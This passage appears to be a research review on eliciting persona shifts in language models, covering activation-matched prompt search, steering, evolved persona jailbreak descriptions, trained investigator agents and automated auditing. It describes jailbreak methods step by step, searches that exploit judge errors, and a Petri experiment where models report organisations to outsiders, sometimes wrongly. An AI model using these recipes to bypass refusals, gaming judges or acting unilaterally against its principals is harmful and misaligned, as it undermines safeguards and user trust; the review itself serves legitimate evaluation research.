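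Rewriting did not noticeably improve the final loss, so a closer match to the steered activations does not explain the better results. The results probably improved because GPT-5.5 recognised hints of German in the fragments and turned them into something like a request. A larger model could follow a request even if it did not react to the original tokens. The remaining search steps could have made the text less readable again, because ActGCG has no fluency penalty.

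Starting the search from a plain request to answer in German left the success rate unchanged for Gemma and Llama and lowered it slightly for the two Qwen models. Akar concludes that the search does not preserve coherence between tokens. The comparison does not include the plain request on its own, so it is unclear whether the optimised suffixes work better than simply asking.

### Soft suffixes

A search over real tokens might fail because no suitable text exists or because it did not find the text. Soft suffixes help distinguish the two. A soft suffix replaces the 20 tokens with 20 vectors that gradient descent can adjust freely, including to values that correspond to no token. It therefore gives an approximate upper bound on how well a text suffix could match the target.

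| Model and strength | Text suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 1 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 2 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 1 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 2 | 96.7 | 70.0 |

At a strength of 1, the soft suffixes did much better on Gemma, so the restriction to real tokens limited the text suffixes. But on Qwen at a strength of 2, the soft suffix did worse because the model often returned empty answers. The upper bound therefore applies only to how closely a suffix matches the target, and a closer match can make the behaviour worse if the target is too extreme.

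A soft suffix cannot replace a prompt search, because its vectors must be fed directly into the model rather than entered as text. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest real token, none of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer.

### What this implies for personas

Akar did not test a persona direction. German is also a favourable case, because the model can already answer in German on request and a detector can easily recognise the language. The second behaviour, answering requests that a model would normally refuse, gave a weaker match, and the success rate depended on how strict the judge was. Akar warns that results for other concepts cannot be predicted from these two.

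For many traits, an effective prompt must exist, because researchers already use instructions that produce the trait to collect positive examples. The German result suggests that a search could rediscover such a prompt from the activations alone, without the trait's name. The result is weaker evidence about traits that a model refuses to show on request, where a search would be most useful.

A constant steering vector may also be an unnatural target for a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt asking for sycophancy shifted the activations of Llama 3.2 3B's response tokens. The shift was strong at some tokens and barely present at others, whereas standard steering adds the same vector to every token. They trained a form of steering that estimates a separate strength for each token, and its best versions outperformed existing steering methods on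 three benchmarks. A prompt might match a target built this way more easily.

There is some theoretical support for treating prompts and steering as related. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) analyses a single attention head with the surrounding activations held fixed. Under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. In the paper's experiments, the match generally became less accurate with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim equivalence for a whole model. Their result also starts from a prompt and finds a steering vector, while ActGCG's main test starts from steering and searches for a prompt.

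Zhu and Zhu also compared steering throughout a response with brief steering that starts at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering that token alone often kept much of the effect. Akar's target, which steers only the few tokens before the reply, may therefore capture much of the effect of steering throughout the response.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

A persona search also needs a trait that the model can be moved towards. Zeng and colleagues sorted 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b into natural, steerable and intractable ones. Natural traits were strong without steering, and steerable traits became stronger with it. They called a trait intractable if it started weak and gained at most 10 points out of 100 at a steering strength of 2.5, or if they could not extract a vector for it.

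The traits fall into four groups. The counts below are in the order steerable, natural, intractable.

| Group | Example | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | empathy | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General | sarcasm | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Primary teaching | patience | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Agentic | resourcefulness | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

Natural traits closely resemble the default assistant persona. All nine agentic traits were natural in both models. Among the clinician traits, the same six were natural in both, and a psychologist who had not seen the results had marked all six as desirable. This is only one expert's opinion, but it fits the idea that post-training sets a model's defaults. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination.

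The labels help in planning a prompt search. Searching for a natural trait has little to gain, while a steerable trait has a direction that affects behaviour and can serve as a target. Zeng and colleagues could usually predict the label without steering, by scoring the model's normal answers to 20 to 40 questions and checking whether it refused to produce positive examples. Their predictions agreed with the full test for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. This method avoids a sweep that took about ten hours per trait for Qwen on one GPU.

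However, a trait can be labelled natural even when its extracted direction doesn't work. Steering gpt-oss towards humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points, but humour still counted as natural because the unsteered model scored highly. A search that targeted this direction could make the model less humorous.

Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen towards two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. They called the result constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points from its level when steered alone, and destructive if both fell by more than 20 points.

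| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 destructive results came from pairs of steerable traits. A natural trait seems to persist when combined with another, and at worst the steerable trait is lost. However, this asymmetry is based on only three general traits that were natural in one model, Qwen. Similar directions were not safer to combine, as the average cosine similarity was 0.24 for destructive pairs and 0.13 for constructive ones. A search for a character with two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm, should therefore include a check that both appear in the responses, because a good score on both directions does not guarantee it.

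To recover the intractable "evil" trait in gpt-oss, Zeng and colleagues used a public fine-tuned variant that prioritizes completing a task over honesty and consent. In that variant, the positive responses averaged 55.6 out of 100 for evil and the negative ones 3.8. Adding the vector to the original model raised its average evil score to 61.6 at the best layer and strength.

Those scores averaged 61.6 with a standard deviation of 44.4, close to the value of about 49 that would result if every answer had scored either 0 or 100. The model therefore probably gave many clearly evil answers and many with almost no sign of the trait. In some of its written reasoning, the model began to move towards harmful content and then turned back to the safety policy. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so the experiment shows that this vector affects behaviour but not that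 it isolates a specific representation of evil.

### Why a search can fail

A failed search for a persona shift may mean that the search was weak, that the direction was a poor target or that the model resists the trait. Each explanation predicts different results in further tests:

| Test | Weak search | Poor direction | Resisted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer along the direction | The trait appears | Little more effect than a random vector | The trait appears only in part, with refusals |
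| Optimise a soft suffix | The trait appears | The activations match but the behaviour does not change | The activations match but refusals continue |
| Use a direction from new examples or a related model | Little improvement | The trait appears | Refusals continue |

Akar's results on Gemma at a strength of 1 suggest that the text search was weak. Text suffixes succeeded on about half the prompts, but soft suffixes succeeded on nearly all of them, so the target itself was effective. More steps, different seeds or a rewritten starting point might close this gap. If repeated searches still fail, there may be no suitable text of that length, though even a long search cannot prove this.

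Testing the direction on only a few questions can be misleading. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that a steering vector may work on some inputs but fail, weaken or reverse on others. An evaluator should therefore steer the model on the same questions that the search uses, and compare the results with those from random vectors of equal length.

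Resistance is the hardest explanation to establish, because a better direction could always change the result. The evidence is stronger if the direction brings out the trait in a related model, the same search succeeds for other traits in the model under study, and that model moves away from the trait in its responses or written reasoning. More than one explanation can apply. For example, steering gpt-oss toward "evil" required a direction from another model, and some resistance still remained.

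## Evolving persona descriptions without access to the model's internals

An evaluator who cannot see a model's weights or activations can still write a description of a character, place it before a set of questions and score the replies. In 2023, researchers had a language model write these descriptions. In 2025, another team added a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates and keeps the best. The team scored descriptions by refusal rate, which fell almost to zero, but the rate of harmful answers to direct requests barely changed.

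### Persona prompts written by a language model

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write persona prompts for GPT-4 itself, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B. They listed 43 categories of content that model providers prohibit, and GPT-4 wrote one question for each. For each question, GPT-4 then proposed five characters who would be willing to answer it and wrote three prompts per character. With three replies per prompt, this gave 45 replies per category and 1,935 per target model.

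GPT-4 also judged whether each reply contained harmful content. The harmful-answer rate rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna. The judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, so the true rates were probably higher. The researchers kept every prompt regardless of how well it worked, so the procedure did not include a search.

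Some of the questions were harmless, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, so a sexist answer reflects the views of the assigned character. The average rate across the three models was 80.74% for sexism and 96.30% for xenophobia. These replies are fairly direct evidence that the models took on the characters' opinions as well as their voices. All three models are now obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest. Lu and colleagues later used persona-based jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues to test the Assistant Axis.

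### The genetic algorithm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, looked for a single description that would lower refusals on any request, whereas Shah and colleagues had matched each character to one question. They started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. GPT-4o removed the names, appearances and backgrounds, which left only personality traits. Each generation then had four steps:

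1. Choose five pairs of descriptions at random. A language model blends each pair into one description of similar length.
2. Choose five descriptions at random. A language model rewords, expands or shortens each one. It always shortens descriptions of more than 100 words and expands those of fewer than ten.
3. Combine each of the ten new descriptions with the same 200 harmful prompts, and use a classifier to measure how often the target model refuses.
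4. Rank all 45 descriptions, old and new, and keep the 35 with the lowest refusal rates.

Researchers call the blending step crossover and the rewriting step mutation. Old descriptions keep their scores, so the lowest refusal rate in the population cannot rise from one generation to the next. A run of 40 generations took 4.5 hours, creating 400 new descriptions and collecting 80,000 replies to score them.

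The 200 prompts came from the jailbreak section of TrustLLM, a benchmark whose requests are already worded to get past refusals. For the final evaluation, Zhang and colleagues used the other 1,200 prompts from that section and 520 direct harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The search had not used any of these, so selection effects should not have inflated the results.

The search mattered more for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini. Before evolution, the best of the 35 starting descriptions lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench from 98.7% to 47.5%, but the best one for GPT-4o lowered its rate only from 99.2% to 93.7%. After 40 generations, the two models had similarly low refusal rates.

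To test whether both operations help, the researchers compared the standard mixture of blends and rewrites with two other versions, one that made ten blends per generation and one that made ten rewrites. They ran each version five times on GPT-4o-mini and compared the first 20 generations. The refusal rate fell fastest with the mixture and slowest with blends alone, probably because blending only recombines traits already in the population, while rewriting can introduce new ones. The experiment measured how quickly the search improved, so blending alone might have caught up in a longer run. The researchers also did not test whether writing 400 unrelated descriptions and keeping the best would have worked as well.

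Variety in the starting population also mattered. The researchers added 30 descriptions from another source and built four populations of 35 from the combined pool. A population of similar descriptions started with lower refusal rates than one chosen for high refusal rates, but it improved little while the other improved steadily. An evaluator who starts with a few variations on one character may therefore conclude too early that a model resists the method.

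### Refusals fell while harmful answers barely changed

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply contained harmful content. The table gives percentages with and without the description that evolved on each model.

| Model and test set | Refusals without | Refusals with | Harmful answers without | Harmful answers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
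| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8 | 3.4 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9 | 2.2 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

On the 520 AdvBench requests, GPT-4o-mini gave about 506 fewer refusals and one more harmful answer. GPT-4o gave about four more harmful answers, which could be chance. On TrustLLM, the harmful-answer rate rose by 6.3 and 7.8 percentage points. With 1,200 prompts, these increases are too large to attribute to chance, but they are much smaller than the falls in the refusal rate of 81.4 and 88.7 points.

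Most replies that were no longer refusals were deflections. With the description, at least 93.7% of GPT-4o-mini's replies on AdvBench were neither refusals nor harmful, compared with at most 1.3% before. In one example, the model answered a request about identity theft with a joke, said it was illegal, and suggested ways to protect an account. A human reader would probably call this a refusal, but it contains none of the usual refusal phrases and the classifier did not count it as one.

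A reply can also count as both a refusal and a harmful answer. GPT-4o-mini's original rates on AdvBench add up to 103.5%, so at least 3.5% of its replies were counted as both. Zhang and colleagues describe replies that begin with a refusal and then give harmful information. Misclassification may account for some of the overlap.

The search had lowered the refusal rate, which was the metric it was scored on, and changing the metric changed the result. In another run on GPT-4o-mini, the researchers selected descriptions by harmful-answer rate. On TrustLLM, the best description from that run produced harmful answers 45.1% of the time and refusals 23.7% of the time. The description selected for low refusals had rates of 28.8% and 3.4%. An evaluator who ranked the two by refusal rate would therefore have judged the less harmful description to be the more harmful one.

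Even the results from the run selected for harmful answers call for some caution. The judge's instructions covered offensive as well as dangerous content, so a threatening tone might have been enough for a positive label. GPT-4o-mini was also both the target and the judge, so the search could have exploited the judge's errors.

Zhang and colleagues also found that combining the evolved descriptions with existing attacks usually produced more harmful answers than the attacks alone.

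### How reliable the gap is

The small measured change in harmful answers is reliable only if the judge can recognise harm in an unusual voice. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 49 of the 50 "harmful" labels and 46 of the 50 "harmless" ones. If those error rates hold on AdvBench, GPT-4o-mini's true harmful-answer rate with the description would be about 12.5%, not 5.0%, and the rate without it would be similar. However, the judge may miss harm more often in a playful reply than in a standard refusal, so the true increase could be larger than measured.

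Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, shows how large such errors can be. Eight models graded the same 900 replies to jailbreak prompts as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The share of replies that were not refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4% depending on the grader, and the share graded as compliance varied much more, from 1.0% to 24.8%. Several small graders labelled as evasive most of the answers that the reference grader considered compliant, and two of the small graders labelled none of those with a fictional frame as compliance. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the eight, so its accuracy on persona-styled answers remains uncertain. Bin Safi recommends reporting both the non-refusal rate and the compliance rate, along with the number of replies in each class.

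Some researchers still treat any response without a refusal as harmful. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of about 30 refusal phrases. With Zhang and colleagues' classifier, this kind of rule would give GPT-4o-mini a harmful-answer rate of 98.7% on AdvBench, almost 20 times the judge's figure.

### Transfer to other models

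The researchers next tested the descriptions on models not used in the search. DeepSeek-V3 received the description evolved on GPT-4o, and the other three received the one evolved on GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the percentage without the description and then with it.

| Target model | AdvBench refusals | AdvBench harmful answers | TrustLLM refusals | TrustLLM harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
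| GPT-4o | 99.2 → 1.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 90.9 → 18.6 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 → 24.6 | 0.2 → 9.6 | 87.6 → 37.1 | 24.9 → 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 → 87.5 | 4.6 → 5.6 | 93.4 → 74.7 | 24.0 → 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7 → 62.7 | 1.9 → 3.3 | 84.4 → 29.1 | 31.4 → 35.7 |

Transfer was strongest between the two OpenAI models, while Llama-3.1-8B still refused most requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their descriptions exploit a fundamental weakness in how models refuse, but the differences between models show that much of the effect depends on the target model.

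Models with a larger fall in refusals did not reliably show a larger rise in harmful answers. On TrustLLM, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by 72.3 points and its harmful-answer rate rose by only 0.2, while Llama's refusal rate fell by 18.7 points and its harmful-answer rate rose by 12.4. Qwen had the largest increase in harmful answers on both test sets, although the search had never scored its replies. An evaluator therefore has to measure both rates on each new model.

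### Whether the persona changed

When refusals fall, the model may have adopted a character who is willing to help, or it may have kept the default assistant's judgement and expressed it in a different voice. The AdvBench results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o fit the second explanation better. The deflections that Zhang and colleagues print sound like another character, and one includes a joke about the speaker's dancing, but the speaker still declines to give the harmful information. Lambert's sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B behaved in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the persona directly, for example by asking the model neutral questions about its identity or opinions.

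Their analysis of the descriptions also suggests a change of style. They tracked three features, including instructions to write short sentences and to use a certain kind of humour. The most common feature in the GPT-4o-mini population appeared in one of 35 descriptions at the start and 29 at the end. In the GPT-4o population, it rose from three to 30. These features may have helped lower the refusal rate, but a feature can also spread because one successful description happened to contain it and its descendants inherited it. Removing each feature from the final descriptions would help separate these explanations.

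By contrast, the description selected for producing harmful answers portrayed a character with selfish and manipulative motives. This is only one run, but it suggests that the choice of score affects whether the search finds a new manner or a character with different values.

Much of the effect comes from the descriptions' meaning, though their exact wording also matters. When GPT-4o paraphrased them, the AdvBench refusal rate rose from 1.3% to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.8% to 26.7% for GPT-4o, but both rates were still far below those without a description. The starting descriptions lowered refusals most when placed in the system prompt, where developers usually put persona instructions, and least at the end of the user's message. This is consistent with the models treating them as instructions about whom to play, although style instructions might show the same pattern.

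To look for a possible mechanism, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each input token influenced Llama-3.1-8B's output on one request. Without a persona description, the most influential tokens named the harmful subject, and the model refused. When the description was added, words about style became the most influential, and the model did not refuse. They conclude that persona prompts draw attention away from sensitive words.

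One request is weak evidence for a general mechanism, especially in the model whose refusals fell least. A description also adds many tokens that can rank above the sensitive ones, and there was no comparison with one of similar length that leaves refusals unchanged. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a different pattern across three model families. Under role-play, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal associated with refusal weakened just before the reply began.

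### Persona and refusal inside the model

Experiments with open models suggest that persona and refusal are separate but connected. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted one direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, far from the −1 of exact opposites. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to an axis built in the same way as the Assistant Axis, with similarities of −0.12 and −0.06. A prompt could therefore weaken refusal with little change in the projection onto that axis.

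Steering Llama towards the compliant persona lowered its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the replies were degenerate text and only 42.2% counted as bypassing the refusal. The refusal rate alone would again have been misleading, this time because of broken output rather than deflection.

Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction from the activations while continuing to steer. Removing it at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, but they had added the direction at the same layer, so this largely undid the steering. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored the rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. So a persona direction can affect whether a model refuses.

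A persona prompt may not lower refusals in the same way. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) isolated the change that a role-play prompt makes to the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B, another open model. Suppressing this persona component alone had almost no effect on the attack's success rate, but suppressing it and strengthening the refusal direction together lowered the rate to 17.5%. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3.1-8B in which a persona refuses a request when created by a system prompt but complies when created by steering, and examples of the reverse.

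For comparison, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven older open models system prompts for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, that were not optimised for an attack. The models gave no harmful answers to direct harmful requests under any of these prompts. The prompts did affect how often the models gave harmful answers to existing attacks, but the effect of the same trait could vary greatly with the combination of model and attack. Changing the personality therefore did not make the models generally willing to cause harm.

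### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o date from 2024, and there seems to be no published test of evolved persona descriptions on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *PersonaHate* (2026), which used ordinary persona prompts. It combined 100 personas with 34 identity groups and asked three models for hateful text. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini may therefore be an unusually easy target. *PersonaHate* identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so it may have counted some deflections as non-refusals.

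Changes in safety training make the refusal rate harder to interpret. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method used for GPT-5 that rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. With this training, the model replaced some outright refusals with safer alternatives or partial answers. The refusal rate could therefore be low before a search scored on refusals has changed the persona.

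Models still refuse explicitly, however. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, without persona prompts. The models complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%, and when they did not comply, they usually refused openly. Many of these requests were plainly harmful, whereas safe-completion training most clearly helps with requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses.

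Li and colleagues label what a reply delivers separately from how it expresses a refusal. A refusal is "implicit" if the reader has to infer it, which would cover many of the deflections in the genetic search. Their judge, GPT-5.5, matched human labels for compliance on 95 of 100 replies, and for explicit versus implicit refusal on 76 of 77 refusals. They did not validate the judge on replies written in the voice of an assigned character, so a persona search would need to do that first.

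## Investigator agents: training a model to write the eliciting prompts

GCG starts a new search for every request, and the genetic algorithm starts a new one for every target model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one language model, the investigator, to read a description of a behaviour and write prompts likely to produce it. Training takes a lot of compute, but each new behaviour then requires only a few samples from the investigator. The method uses the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients or activations.

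### Strings, rubrics and the reward

The researchers specify a target in one of two ways. In string elicitation, the target model must produce an exact string, and the reward is the log-probability of that string given the prompt. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. In rubric elicitation, the target is a question $R$ about the response, together with a desired answer $a$. Another language model, the verifier, reads the response $y$ and assigns a probability to that answer. The investigator should maximise:

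$$J=\mathbb{E}[\log p_v(a\mid R,y)]+\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x\mid R,a)]-\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[-\log p_m(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the investigator $p_\theta$, $y$ is the target model's response to it, and $p_v$ is the verifier. The first term is the expected log-probability of the desired answer. The second is entropy, which is high when the investigator spreads probability over many prompts. The third is a fluency penalty like EPO's, calculated with the target model $p_m$.

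### Training the investigator

For an exact string, training has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then train the investigator on the pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the prompt from the response.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO). Sample several prompts for each target string, compare them in pairs, and train the investigator to prefer the prompt that makes the string more probable.
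3. Frank-Wolfe iterations. Repeat the second step, but lower the reward for prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would already write. The final investigator is a mixture of the models from all rounds.

Rubrics require two models. The first learns to write responses that satisfy the rubric, and the second learns to write prompts that produce those responses. Both go through the same three training steps.

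Suppose the rubric question is whether the response sounds like a ship's captain speaking, and the desired answer is "yes". The first model writes two responses. Response A tells the user to hold a steady course and trust the crew, and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Response B lists a captain's duties in neutral prose and gets a probability of 0.2. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −1.61, so DPO trains the model to prefer A. The verifier's score affects training only at this stage.

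The second model then looks for prompts that make the target model produce response A. In the third step, the reward for a prompt is:

$$r=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_\theta(x\mid y)$$

Here $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ is how likely the investigator from the earlier rounds is to write the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for repeating a strategy. With invented log-probabilities, two prompts might compare as follows:

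| Prompt | Response A given the prompt | Prompt from earlier investigator | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a captain's speech | −12 | −4 | −10 | −11.6 |
| A deckhand asks for advice | −15 | −20 | −5 | −13 |

Without the penalty, the request to reword a speech has the higher reward. A weight of 0.5 reverses the order, but a weight of 0.1 does not. Li and colleagues used 0.1 for their personality rubrics, 0.5 for harmful strings, and 2 for harmful requests.

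The researchers also trained a single model to write prompts directly from rubrics. On rubrics made from ordinary conversations, its average verifier score was −1.13, the same as after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two-stage method scored −0.70, slightly better than the prompts the rubrics were made from (−0.77).

### Harmful strings and requests

The investigator and the main target model were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each target, the investigator wrote 25 prompts and the researchers reported the result for the best one. After DPO, the investigator succeeded on 98.8% of 574 harmful strings and all 50 harmful requests, compared with 2.6% and 42% after supervised fine-tuning alone. GCG's published rates are below 60% on both, but they come from Llama 2 and a different set of tests, so the comparison is only rough.

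Several of the attacks printed in the paper asked the model to play a criminal or a sociopath, although the investigator was not specifically rewarded for using personas. It may have learned this approach from WildChat, the dataset used for its supervised fine-tuning, which contains real conversations and may include attacks written by people. When the researchers used a synthetic dataset instead, the success rate on harmful requests stayed at 100% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 26% to 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the transfer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have depended on human attack styles in WildChat.

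### The personality rubrics

A test closer to persona shifts used 3,804 rubrics, which GPT-4o produced by extracting descriptions of behaviour from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. One is met if the response suggests a speaker who has intrusive thoughts and tries to suppress them with repetitive actions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was both the target and the verifier, and GPT-4o mini judged the final responses. The table also includes 3,600 rubrics for hallucinations, taken from wrong answers in TruthfulQA.

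| Investigator | Personality success (%) | Personality verifier score | Hallucination success (%) | Hallucination verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | −1.226 | 81.7 | −3.047 |
| DPO | 80.6 | −0.802 | 83.7 | −2.685 |
| All Frank-Wolfe rounds | 80.7 | −0.798 | 85.2 | −2.612 |

DPO improved the success rate on personality rubrics by about five points, too large a gain to attribute to chance with this many rubrics. The Frank-Wolfe rounds added almost nothing. The comparison lacks an important baseline, a plain instruction to speak as someone with the described trait.

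Taking the best of 25 prompts gives a higher success rate than a typical prompt has on its own. If each prompt independently had a 6.4% chance of working, about 81% of rubrics would have at least one success in 25 attempts.

The printed examples raise a more serious doubt about whether the persona changed. They concern a person who cannot throw things away. In the example from each round after supervised fine-tuning, the prompt supplied a first-person passage by such a person and asked the model to rewrite it. A default assistant would treat this as ordinary editing, and its response would satisfy the rubric because the speaker in the passage has the trait. The verifier receives the response but not the prompt, so it cannot tell whether the model adopted a new character or only edited the passage.

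The two-stage method may encourage such prompts because the second model's reward depends on reproducing a particular text, and an easy way to do that is to supply most of the text and ask for small changes. The weak penalty for repeated strategies may also explain why every round used a similar request. Li and colleagues report that some of their investigators exploited weaknesses in the LLM judges.

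### Why many different prompts are useful

One successful prompt shows that a shift is possible, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a model answers in a captain's voice when a deckhand asks about a storm, the cause could be the nautical vocabulary, the user's job or the request for advice. If the voice also appears when an accountant asks about tides, but not when a deckhand asks about tax, the subject of the question seems to matter more than the user's job.

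There is also a mathematical reason to value diversity. In string elicitation with $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, the best possible investigator would sample each prompt in proportion to

$$p_m(x)\,p_m(y\mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of prompts that could have led to the response, if prompts occurred as often as the target model predicts. Real users may write different prompts. The weights for the rubric experiments were also 0.2 and 0.1, for which the ideal distribution is proportional to

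$$p_m(x)^{0.5}\,p_m(y\mid x)^5$$

A prompt that makes the response twice as likely would appear 32 times as often, instead of twice as often. The investigator's samples would therefore over-represent the most effective prompts and could not be used to estimate how common each cause is.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for situations, in the form of categories of user queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes a category, another writes realistic queries that fit it, and a reward model rates how badly the target's responses violate a principle of good character. The category's score is an average over its queries, so a single unusual prompt has limited influence. A filter also measures whether a query explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, which would help exclude requests like the rewriting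 tasks above.

They tested seven models against 12 principles taken from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Both of their search algorithms found higher-scoring categories than random sampling with the same number of queries. Features of a query can interact. In one category, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity when they were both written in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

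This is more useful for prevention than one strange prompt, because a developer can add training data for the whole category. But not every violation involves a change of persona. For example, the default assistant could have produced the sexist course names that one model suggested for a graduation party.

### How often ordinary prompts produce a behaviour

To estimate how often a shift will occur in use, an evaluator needs to know how often users write each kind of prompt and how often the model shifts in response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the second quantity a query's elicitation probability. They use the largest values found in a small test to forecast risks across orders of magnitude more queries.

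If one query in a million is of a certain kind, and the model leaves its default persona in 1% of its replies to such queries, the shift would occur about ten times in a billion queries. A search can find such a query and repeated sampling can measure the 1%, but estimating how common these queries are requires data on real use.

Transluce, which also took part in the investigator work, has measured how often prompts elicit unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts. Each behaviour follows a single user message. The researchers found the prompts with a white-box search that evolves them towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generates and tests large numbers of them. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate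 how often each pattern occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them.

Some of the patterns concern the model's identity, such as denying that it is an AI or claiming to have a physical body. These are fairly direct evidence of a change of persona, because they contradict how the default assistant describes itself. Other patterns may have little to do with persona. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, which could lower a projection onto the English Assistant Axis without any change of character.

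The searches often exploited gaps in the rubrics. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To fix such errors, people labelled transcripts the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels. This tests the judge better than validating it once on ordinary responses, because the labelled examples include transcripts the search selected because they fooled the judge.

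### Automated auditors

An automated auditor holds a whole conversation with the target model instead of writing a single prompt. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) begins with a seed instruction, a short scenario description written by a person. An auditor model writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tool calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try another approach, which the simulated users in Lu and colleagues' drift study did not do. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.

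The first published tests ran 111 seeds on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 2,775 scores for each target on every dimension. Anthropic warns that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, so it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

One experiment tested how a model's assigned role affects its actions. The auditor placed models inside fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among routine documents. Models working autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing were much more likely to report it to outsiders than models in assistant-like roles, which usually told the user. Some models also tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though this was harmless according to the documents.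 Anthropic thinks this supports the idea that the models were playing a part in what looked like a whistleblower story. The models may instead have misunderstood the documents, because the messages about the water also included discussion of keeping it secret.

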